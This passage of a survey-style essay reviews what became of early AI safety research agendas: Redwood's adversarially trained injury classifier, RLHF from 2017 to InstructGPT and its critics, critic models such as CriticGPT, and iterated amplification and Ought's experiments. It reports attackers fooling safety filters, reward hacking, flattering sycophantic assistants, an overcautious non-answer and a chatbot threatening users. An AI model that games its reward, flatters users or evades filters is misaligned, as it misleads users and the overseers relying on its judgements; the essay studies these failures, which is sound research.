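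Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, tested the simpler version, with people as the adversary. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) credits Christiano with proposing the project. A language model received three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, in which no one was supposed to be injured. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence described an injury and rejected the sentence if that probability was above a threshold. An injury that the classifier missed counted as a catastrophe.

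In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (AXRP, 2022), Ziegler said he followed Christiano in separating the difficulty of judging a system's work from the difficulty of avoiding rare disasters. The experiment used a stand-in task that let it concentrate on avoiding disasters, because most people can recognise an injury in a story.

The team trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled examples from fan fiction and then attacked it in three rounds, retraining it after each:

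1. Contractors wrote injurious examples that the classifier scored as safe. This produced 1,492 examples for training.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased them, which added 12,514 more.
3. Contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This added another 4,904.

| Measure | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
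| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random sample, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Comparisons won against unfiltered text | 49.3% | 49.4% |

After adversarial training, attackers needed about twice as long to fool the filter, and the text was nearly as good as without a filter. The filter missed two injuries in a random sample of about 100,000 sentences. At that rate, it would miss about 2,000 in 100 million. The low miss rate was largely due to a very strict threshold, which rejected any sentence with more than about a 0.2% chance of an injury. Adversarial training did not reduce misses in the random sample.

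Four months later, Redwood Research published a much harsher assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team had hoped for a system that never, as far as anyone could tell, produced injurious text, but they "fell well short of that target" and regretted the positive tone of their first announcement. One of them had since used the tool for about 40 minutes to write a sentence that begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

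Redwood Research suggested several reasons:

- The contractors' instructions rewarded low scores, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a vague hint that someone had died the day before. The classifier hardly ever trained on the worst failures.
- The team updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool, which let contractors reuse the same tricks.
- The classifier may have learned to recognise the style of the attacks and not the injuries. In that case, the doubled search times exaggerate how robust it became.
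- A small model could fail simply because it did not understand a sentence. The disasters that worried the team would require a system to do something skilful, such as hacking a data centre, which it could avoid by not trying.

Redwood's researchers did not think they had shown that the approach fails, since better execution might have changed the result. They planned to continue with simpler tasks that a computer could check, and to test simple forms of relaxed adversarial training. By 2023 Redwood appears to have largely given up this line of work.

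Larger models are still vulnerable to hostile inputs. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, pointed out in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that attackers could defeat even superhuman game-playing systems, and warned that worst-case performance might keep lagging behind average performance. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past a filter meant to stop its model Claude from helping with chemical weapons. Within about a week, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge. The combination of a strict classifier and paid attackers resembles Redwood's design, although nothing shows that it came from there.

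### Verdicts

The calibrated speech recogniser was **built in changed form**. Hendrycks and Gimpel cited the agenda and tested speech in noise, but they detected unfamiliar recordings instead of producing reliable confidence estimates. The problem was important, and their baseline influenced a field of research. Very large training sets have since made the project unnecessary for improving accuracy, but speech recognisers still can't reliably warn users of errors.

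No one ever started building the simulated world with misheard speech. Developers of ordinary products had to deal with the problem of when to ask for clarification anyway, because it turned out to matter for those products.

Google Brain **started and dropped** its contest. The warm-up produced a perfect score, but the stage that would have tested whether a system could avoid all confident mistakes never opened.

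The simple form of Christiano's adversarial training was **built as proposed**. Redwood ran the project he had suggested, with his goal, but did not achieve it. The project's main contribution was an unusually frank account of why training against attackers who find only borderline failures does not make a system safe from the worst ones.

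## Was learning from human judgement built, and did it help safety?

The cartpole test with hidden rewards was the first step of the 2016 proposal on scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues then wanted to try Atari games in which the agent chooses when to see its reward. The agent might request the number of points it earned on the frame where an enemy ship blew up, and learn the whole game from a handful of such answers. The next step would be a task with a more complicated reward, such as teaching a robot to walk. If the agent needed few enough answers, a person could supply them directly.

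Learning from human judgement is the part of the agenda that reached the public. It led to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's judgements supplies the reward.

### The 2017 experiments

A year after the agenda, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without showing them the score. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalled that he had considered simulating the human feedback, but that Dario Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that using real people would make the demonstration more compelling.

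The people compared short video clips instead of handing out points, because they found it easier to be consistent that way. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent acted, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusted its policy to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. The software cut pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour. A person chose the better clip, called them equal, or declined to compare them.
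3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. If these add up to $R_A$ for clip A and $R_B$ for clip B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}.$$

Only the difference between the totals matters, much as in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

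Suppose the goal is a backflip. In clip A the robot tips halfway over, and in clip B it hops on the spot. An untrained reward model gives A a total reward of 1 and B a total of 2, so it predicts a probability of $e^1/(e^1+e^2)$, or 27%, that a person will choose A. The person does choose A. Training minimises $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. This loss is 1.31 here and would have been 0.31 if the person had chosen B. Training therefore raises the total for A and lowers the total for B. If the two totals end up swapped, the predicted probability of A rises to 73%. After many such comparisons, the reward increases as the robot gets closer to a full flip, and the RL algorithm can train the robot to maximise it.

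People also make careless mistakes. If the totals differ by 10, the formula gives the less likely answer almost no chance, so one mistake adds about 10 to the quantity that training minimises. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which reduces that to about 3.

The amount of feedback was small:

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
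| Simulated robots, eight tasks | 700 per task | Nearly matched RL with the true reward |
| Atari, seven games | 5,500 per game | Learned most games, usually less well than with the true score |
| Backflip | 900, in under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Driving level with other cars | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time |

The backflip was the best argument for the method, because nobody knew how to write a reward function for one. The Atari results were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better when trained on human feedback than on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car. In Q*bert, it never got past the first level with human feedback. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so human feedback was no longer too expensive to use.

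They also trained three reward models and asked people about the clips the models disagreed on most. This resembles the 2016 suggestion that the agent should request the most informative rewards. Choosing clips this way mattered less than expected, and in some tasks choosing them at random worked better.

Getting human feedback throughout training mattered more. When people made all their comparisons at the start, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this could produce an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

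Other researchers had trained agents on human ratings and comparisons for years. Christiano and colleagues followed the basic approach of papers from 2012 and 2014 but scaled it up to much more complex tasks. Earlier experiments had often used hand-designed features.

### DeepMind's plan for harder tasks

Three of the six authors, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, then helped write DeepMind's 2018 agenda on reward modelling. Leike and colleagues wanted to separate what an agent should achieve from how it achieves it. Researchers could then check the reward model on its own and replace the agent with a more capable one without collecting all the feedback again.

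The plan assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data and that results are easier to judge than to produce. Leike and colleagues noted that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it, but they thought the assumption would hold if the agent also had to explain its answer.

In the further step, which they called *recursive* reward modelling, trained agents help people judge the next agent. Besides the fantasy novelist, they gave the example of an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. Its judge has to tell whether the experiments were sound and the results new. A second agent could check these points, and people might be able to train that reviewer directly, because reviewing a paper is easier than writing one.

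Leike and colleagues didn't know whether errors would accumulate from one agent to the next. They also pointed out that the next agent may do anything with aspects of the work that the assistants fail to check. They stressed that success was not guaranteed and the agenda set out research questions, not a finished plan for safe AI.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" called reward hacking possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. It included results from a recent Atari study by DeepMind and OpenAI. The learned reward followed the real score closely in some games, such as Beam Rider, but poorly in others, such as Breakout. When the experimenters stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent on it, the predicted reward kept rising while the real score plummeted.

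### From games to chat assistants

Christiano had wanted to use language models from the start. He tried a prototype in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then and built a larger team for this work in 2018. Christiano later wrote that his schedule for it had been about two and a half times too optimistic.

The team's first results came from GPT-2, a model that continues a text one word or part of a word at a time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues began with a task whose true reward they knew, using a program that rated the mood of a text in place of a person. With 20,000 to 60,000 of the program's answers, the language model did nearly as well as one trained directly on the ratings. The experiment applied the method from DeepMind's agenda to text instead of a game.

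A language model that maximises a learned reward can drift into nonsense that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues discouraged this with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for the response $y$ to the prompt $x$, $\rho$ is the original model, and $\pi$ is the model in training. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the new model is 20 times as likely as the original to give a certain response, the penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 20$, or about 0.3, so the response has to score at least that much higher to offset it.

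After training on 5,000 human choices, a model wrote cheerful or vivid text that people preferred to the original model's at least 86% of the time. Summaries went less well. After 60,000 choices, the model had become what Ziegler and colleagues called a "smart copier", and 98% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles came straight from the source. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, but they liked the article's first three sentences even better. The model had learned to satisfy raters who were not judging what the researchers cared about. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the raters were checking for copied sentences as a quick way to check for accuracy.

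In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues fixed much of this by supervising the raters more closely. They collected comparisons in large batches, answered the raters' questions in a chat room and monitored how often the raters agreed with them. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. People preferred the summaries of Reddit posts written by a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Longer summaries explained part of the improvement, but not most of it.

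Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost anything that OpenAI's customers asked for. They called the result InstructGPT, and trained it in three stages:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
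3. An RL algorithm trained the language model to get a high score from the reward model on another 31,000 prompts.

People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often on tasks where it was supposed to rely on a given text (21% against 41%). The extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

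| Work | Largest model (adjustable values) | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Small networks for games and robots | 700 to 5,500 comparisons per task |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 0.8 billion | 5,000 for style, 60,000 for summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 6.7 billion | About 65,000 comparisons |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 175 billion | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts |

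OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and other companies trained their assistants in similar ways.

There is unusually good evidence that this work descended from the agendas. Christiano co-wrote the 2016 agenda and all four papers in the table, and Dario Amodei co-wrote the agenda and the first three papers. John Schulman, another co-author of the agenda, worked on InstructGPT with Jan Leike and with Carroll Wainwright, who had previously built SafeLife. Ouyang and colleagues trace their method to the 2017 paper and describe RLHF as a building block for recursive reward modelling, debate and amplification. Christiano gives the same history. But he had been writing about the idea since 2015, so the published agenda may have mattered less than the people who wrote it.

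### Models that help people to judge

OpenAI also built the first level of the recursive plan, after Leike moved there from DeepMind. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. In one example, a summary describes a story about a quiet king as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the story takes place in a video game.

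People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people working alone. The critiques helped about as much when someone had written the summary to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to fault.

Less encouragingly, Saunders and colleagues found that models were worse at explaining what was wrong with a summary than at telling good summaries from bad ones, and that this gap did not shrink as models grew. A model's critiques may therefore omit relevant knowledge that the model has, and a person who relies on them will miss it. The summaries were also fairly easy to judge, taking people at most about ten minutes, so the experiment did not test the hard cases for which Leike and colleagues had designed the plan.

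In 2024 OpenAI applied the idea to computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained with RLHF to look for errors in code written by a language model. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", although most of those tasks did not involve code.

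The critic sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead the person it was meant to help. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer imaginary ones. This supports the basic idea of the 2018 agenda, that a person with an assistant can judge better than either alone.

Most of the rest of the plan has not been built. Saunders and colleagues left it to future work to train a model on the improved judgements, and then to train critics that help people judge other critics. OpenAI's work on summarising books part by part did train a model on judgements that people made with help, and Saunders and colleagues count it as a variant of recursive reward modelling. But nobody appears to have published a longer chain, in which each trained assistant helps people judge a more capable one, or to have tried the agenda's examples of a novelist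 and a researcher. It is not yet known whether errors accumulate along such a chain.

### What reward models do now

Reward models are now one source of feedback among several, and some methods do without them. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists three such methods, of which the best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023. DPO follows from the two formulas above. If training with the penalty worked perfectly, the final model would satisfy

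$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \quad \text{so} \quad r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. It cancels out when a person compares two responses, because only the difference between their rewards matters. One can therefore put this expression into the formula for comparisons and adjust the language model until it predicts people's choices, without training a separate reward model or running RL. The human comparisons remain, but the reward model disappears.

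Developers have also replaced some human judges with language models. In a method that Anthropic published in December 2022, a language model compares pairs of responses according to a list of written principles, and a reward model learns from those choices. Anthropic used this method to make its assistant less harmful, but still relied on human comparisons to make it helpful. AI feedback is cheaper than human feedback, and it lets developers write down what they want. It doesn't by itself solve scalable oversight, because the judging model can make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the principles.

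For mathematics and programming, an automatic check can often replace both. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train the reasoning of its R1 model, released in January 2025. It avoided learned reward models for this training because it had found that they could lead to reward hacking, but it later used them for qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness.

This division of labour has largely persisted. Automatic checks supply much of the reward when models learn to reason and write software, while reward models score qualities such as tone, as they did for the "Nerdy" personality that led ChatGPT to mention goblins. Leading companies publish little about how much each source contributes. Models can exploit automatic checks too, as the cheating on coding tests shows, and no such checks exist for the novels and research papers mentioned in the 2018 agenda.

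### Did RLHF mainly make AI more profitable?

The success of ChatGPT led to an argument about whether safety researchers should have developed RLHF at all. Christiano defended the work in January 2023, arguing that researchers need a basic solution before they can study where it fails. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI systems on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in what would go wrong if someone did. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all depend on learning from such judgements, and nobody could have tested them without this first step.

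He wanted researchers to justify each RLHF project by the failures it would address, and did not claim that all such work improves safety. One priority he named was tasks that people cannot easily judge.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made the opposing case in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He compared the effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. In his view, safety researchers had removed an obstacle to selling the technology and so left less time to make it safe.

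Christiano replied that RLHF was "just not that important" to profits. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had nearly the same effect. In his view, ChatGPT caused a sensation because it was easy to use and because most people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have found out soon anyway, at the latest when OpenAI released GPT-4.

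The InstructGPT results give Habryka some support. Ouyang and colleagues reported that it won 73% of comparisons with their baseline, a model that had learned only by imitation. They also reported that RLHF had made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size had. A company that wants to sell a language model would care about both results. But these comparisons don't show what imitation could achieve with the same budget, since the contractors ranked responses to many more prompts than they wrote responses for. Stiennon and colleagues had wanted to make a fair comparison for summaries but could not collect enough good examples.

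Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF, and called it "economically unviable". He was relying on another forum member's guess that Microsoft had trained the chatbot without RLHF. The example would be strong evidence if that guess were correct.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they put numbers on their claims. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to a total of that size.

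| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner very capable AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Main reason for the difference | Most of the investment would have come anyway | This money goes more directly into building such systems, and more companies join the race |

These are guesses about the release of ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF accounts for only part of that. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

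They also disagreed about whether someone else would have developed the method. Christiano was certain that someone would have, sooner or later. Another defence in the same discussion was that John Schulman's team would have built something equally good. Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman was also motivated by safety, and the only other company with a similar system was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI.

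If other companies would soon have developed RLHF for commercial reasons, safety researchers deserve little blame for speeding up AI, but also little credit for making today's assistants better behaved. Critics who say that only safety researchers would have developed it must also credit them with whatever good it did.

A separate and probably better objection is that the work came too early. One defender of the work conceded that most methods meant to build on RLHF did not work well with GPT-3 and started to work only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models about a hundredth of the size they actually needed. Researchers could have worked on something else while they waited for others to develop RLHF.

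### When the reward model is wrong

The other main criticism is that RLHF teaches models to please people rather than serve them. Experiments on summaries had already shown how this can happen. Stiennon and colleagues optimized a series of models more and more strongly against the same reward model. People liked the summaries better at first, but then quality fell while the predicted reward kept rising, until the highest-scoring summaries were the ones people liked least.

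*Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells a more extreme case from OpenAI. A model rewarded for positive text came to describe a wedding party whatever the prompt was, because wedding parties scored best. The penalty for moving away from the original model is meant to prevent such results, but it only limits how far the model can move and doesn't correct the reward.

Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is hard to detect because the people giving feedback may like it. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that five leading assistants consistently behaved this way, and that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written response that agreed with the user to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and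 thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy in check.

InstructGPT had shown a milder version of the problem. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because they had told the contractors to reward modesty.

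Critics conclude that RLHF hides problems. A model that has learned to look good to its judges may be harder to correct than one that is openly bad, and its developers may feel safer than they should. Christiano agreed that some behaviour only looks fine, but answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF and study them, and that developers without it would have covered up the same faults by cruder means. He also thought that realistic examples of models that mislead their judges would be useful for testing remedies.

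Events since then support both of them. Sycophancy became a well-studied problem largely because millions of people were using models trained on human approval. But OpenAI's tests did not stop the release of the flattering version of GPT-4o, even though the company had more experience with RLHF than anyone.

*Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of a 2023 survey, took a similar view. It said that the method "faces many old problems" and asked companies to disclose more about how they use it. The agendas had foreseen much of this. Leike and colleagues warned in 2018 about loopholes in the reward model, but left open whose preferences an AI system should learn. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose whose preferences to use, and acknowledged that InstructGPT reflects those of about 40 contractors, who agreed with each other 73% of the time, and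 of the researchers who instructed them.

### Verdicts

Christiano and colleagues carried out the later steps of the 2016 project on learning from scarce rewards. People gave the feedback, much as Amodei and colleagues had suggested, but they made comparisons instead of giving individual rewards. This supports the earlier verdict of **built in changed form**.

Both of DeepMind's projects were also **built in changed form**. Researchers had tried reward models on games with a hidden score before the 2018 agenda appeared, and Ziegler and colleagues soon applied the method to text. OpenAI built assistants that help people judge summaries and code, but not the long chain of assistants that gave the recursive plan its name.

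RLHF made a real but limited contribution to safety. It made language models much better at following instructions and somewhat more truthful, at little extra cost, and it gave researchers a working system on which to test more ambitious ideas. It probably also made more capable AI arrive a few days to a few months sooner. RLHF was meant to solve the problem of supervising work that people cannot judge, but that problem remains unsolved because a reward model trained on mistaken judgements learns the mistakes too. Critic models such as CriticGPT address the problem more directly, but they have received far less attention than RLHF, which made chatbots popular.

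## What came of splitting hard questions into easy ones?

A reward model can only learn judgements that people can make, so it is of little use for work that nobody can judge. Paul Christiano proposed having people break such work into smaller questions. Few people could tell which of two designs for a city's transport system is better, but many could list the questions that matter, such as what each design would cost and whom it would serve badly, and then weigh the answers. In iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), people show a model how to split questions and combine answers, and the model answers the smaller questions itself.

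IDA relies on factored cognition, which means dividing a large task into small pieces, each done by a person or model that sees little of the rest. IDA could fail if machines cannot learn this way, or if people cannot split the questions that matter. OpenAI tested the first possibility on puzzles, and Ought, a non-profit research group, tested the second with people.

### Learning to multiply

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, explained the method with multiplication. Suppose a neural network can already add. People teach it the products of single digits, multiplication by 10, and how to split a product, as in 8 × 17 = 8 × 10 + 8 × 7. The network then goes through two steps again and again:

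1. In amplification, it splits slightly harder products into ones it can already do, and combines the results.
2. In distillation, it trains on those results until it can answer the harder products directly, without splitting them.

Evans and colleagues split 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19. Training could reach it in four rounds:

| Round | Products the network works out by splitting, then learns to answer directly |
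|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 19 = 30 + 27 = 57; 4 × 19 = 40 + 36 = 76; 8 × 19 = 80 + 72 = 152 |
| 2 | 30 × 19 = 10 × 57 = 570; 80 × 19 = 10 × 152 = 1,520 |
| 3 | 300 × 19 = 10 × 570 = 5,700; 84 × 19 = 1,520 + 76 = 1,596 |
| 4 | 384 × 19 = 5,700 + 1,596 = 7,296 |

In the last round, the network only has to look up two products and add them. Without distillation, it would have to split every question down to single digits, and the work can grow exponentially. If each question splits into two, twenty levels produce more than a million questions.

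Evans and colleagues had not built this example, and they warned that it could easily fail. A small network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one step even from correct answers, and here it would train on its own answers, including the wrong ones. They took some encouragement from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which trains a network to approximate quickly what a long search through possible moves would find. AlphaZero plays far better than people, though not perfectly.

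In AlphaZero, however, the rules of the game determine who won. IDA has no such external standard, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how people split the questions and combine the results. This appealed to safety researchers because nobody would have to write down a goal for a task too complicated to check.

### OpenAI's puzzles

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested IDA on five kinds of puzzle. One amounts to predicting where a card in a 64-card deck will be after, say, 50 repeats of the same shuffle. The model can split this question in half by asking where the card will be after 25 shuffles, then where a card starting from that position will be after 25 more. Another puzzle is to find the shortest distance between two points on a map of 64 points and 128 one-way connections. The model can ask which point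 comes right after the start on the shortest route, ask how far the destination is from that point, and add one.

The model learned all five puzzles without being given the correct answers to the hard questions. It learned almost as quickly as an ordinary model trained on those answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 outside examples of how to split questions for each puzzle, whereas the ordinary model needed tens of millions of solved examples.

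This was a useful result, because a model that learns from its own answers might have failed to improve or got steadily worse. But a short program written for each puzzle did the splitting, and no people took part. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments therefore did not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

### The three projects of 2019

OpenAI had trained a separate model for each puzzle, and each puzzle split into smaller versions of itself. Evans and colleagues wanted a single model that could split many kinds of question, and they proposed three projects toward building one.

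The first was high-school mathematics. DeepMind had published a large set of computer-generated problems, on which the best ordinary network got 76% right, and 50% when the quantities went beyond its training range. An IDA model would work in stages. For example, to find the slope of $f(x) = x(x-2) + 3x^3$ at $x = 1$, it could rewrite the function as $3x^3 + x^2 - 2x$, differentiate that to get $9x^2 + 2x - 2$, and substitute 1 for $x$ to get 9. Evans and colleagues hoped it would beat the ordinary network on larger problems, or match it after training on fewer solved examples.

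The second project was on neural program interpretation, where a network learns to imitate every step a program takes, not just its output. A sorting program works by calling smaller procedures, so a record of one run already shows a task split into smaller ones. The aim was to use IDA to compress such a run into a single step.

The third was adaptive computation, or deciding how much work to do on each question. A model trained by IDA can answer quickly, by responding directly, or slowly, by splitting the question into easier ones. It could use the slow method only when its confidence in the direct answer was low. This would require well-calibrated confidence, which Amodei and colleagues had also wanted in a speech recogniser.

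Evans and colleagues wrote that they were not working on any of the three projects themselves and were looking for collaborators. Two readers commented on the forum post that announced the projects, *Machine Learning Projects on IDA*, asking to hear from anyone who took them up or decided not to.

#### Richard Möhn's reimplementation

The closest known attempt, which was not one of the three, came from Richard Möhn, a software developer in southern Japan. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, he wrote that he wanted to know what happens to IDA when whoever answers the questions sometimes fails. Suppose 1% of the simplest answers are wrong, every question splits into two, and any wrong answer makes the final answer wrong. After six levels of splitting, the final answer depends on 64 simple ones, and the chance that all of them are right is $0.99^{64}$, or about 53%.

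OpenAI had released its code with a warning not to expect it to run. William Saunders, who co-wrote the 2019 projects, and Möhn got it working. Möhn's repository, *amplification*, includes a version small enough to learn the shuffling puzzle on an ordinary computer in about 25 minutes. Möhn then made the overseer fail at random. In his first report, *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, he found that the model learned to be more reliable than the process that trained it. So errors don't have to accumulate as in the calculation above, at least if they are random and the task is easy. He thought he learned little from the other results, some of which his own mistakes had made useless.

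Möhn planned to repeat the tests with reinforcement learning but appears never to have done so. Christiano had paid for nine months of his work but did not continue the funding, and two funds rejected his applications. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), Möhn attributed this partly to knowing too little machine learning and living far from other researchers.

Saunders also added the option of a Universal Transformer to the code, a network that can spend more steps on harder inputs. This may be connected with the third project, since Evans and colleagues had listed the design as relevant to adaptive computation, but he could have had other reasons for adding it.

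### Ought's experiments with people

Stuhlmüller ran Ought, which was testing the more basic question of whether people could split up hard questions at all. Ought (2018) began with seven one-hour sessions in which groups tried to solve problems together in small pieces. Each session had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In most sessions, each person had about 90 seconds per piece. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one or two hours, so they finished only a few.

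In a looser version called Relay, each participant worked on a programming puzzle for ten minutes and left notes for the next. Ninety-eight people signed up, and they made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four. One participant reported that people spent most of their time catching up on the notes, until somebody ignored them and solved the puzzle alone. It is hard to know how much the splitting contributed to the low success rate, since some participants could not have solved these puzzles even with unlimited time. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

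#### A judge with 650 characters

In March 2019 Ought switched from splitting the work to splitting its evaluation. If an expert, human or artificial, can already produce good answers, then people only need to recognise them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) described the new game:

1. A judge has to answer a question such as what a critic thinks of an album, but may read at most 650 characters, so never the whole review.
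2. Two experts have read the review. One gives an honest answer, and the other gives a wrong answer that sounds plausible.
3. The judge may ask up to six further questions. Each one starts a new game, in which a different judge chooses between two expert answers.
4. The experts may lie about anything except the wording and position of quotations.

More than 60 participants spent over 150 hours a week on these games. After several months, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer. Many games were also far too long. If every judge asked all six questions, the third level alone would need 216 games. One game ran for over two months, used 22 participants and 195 assignments, and produced no answer. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single line of questioning to follow and concede the rest.

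Ought had also expected participants to develop good strategies as they tried to win. Instead, they found tricks that suited the rules and the music reviews but probably wouldn't work elsewhere. Ought decided that its own staff would have to design the strategies.

#### The film-review experiment

Ought (2020) therefore tried something simpler. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from a few subclaims, each supported by quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was to be true.

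Several judges rated each step, and an argument was only as strong as its weakest step. Ought accepted a claim if

$$\min_s \, q(s) > t,$$

where $q(s)$ is a chosen percentile of the ratings for step $s$ and $t$ is a threshold. For example, if four judges rate a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the claim fails at any threshold above that.

The table shows the results when Ought chose the percentile and threshold separately for each kind of argument, so as to accept few false claims.

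| What the judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 2 | 2 of 25 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 11 | 9 of 25 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 11 | 10 of 24 | 69% |

The method could evidently tell some valid arguments from invalid ones. But Ought had picked these settings after seeing the data, and the results depended heavily on them. For the arguments with subclaims, the best setting was close to trusting the most sceptical judge. With the median judge and a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%, and four in ten of the accepted claims were false. The judges disagreed widely about the same step, even though each argument had only one to five.

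The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim, that a film features high-school activists, was supported by quotations describing the characters as "rich kids" and "brats". The review made clear that they were immature adults, but only through details scattered across several paragraphs, which no short quotation could convey. Another argument had four plausible subclaims that together did not support its conclusion. The opposing expert had no way to point this out, because experts could rebut only with quotations and a gap in an argument cannot be quoted.

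Some of this is a fault of the rules, and Ought proposed letting experts explain their objections. The first example is harder to dismiss, because when a text's meaning depends on the whole, a judge who sees only one piece may be confidently wrong.

### Why Ought stopped

Ought wanted to extend the experiments to larger arguments and eventually to claims about whole collections of books. Instead, it ended them around the turn of the year and moved on to forecasting tools, then to Elicit, an AI assistant that finds and summarises research papers. Evans announced the film-review report on the forum LessWrong, where the only commenter asked whether this was the last update and what that implied for the approach, but got no reply.

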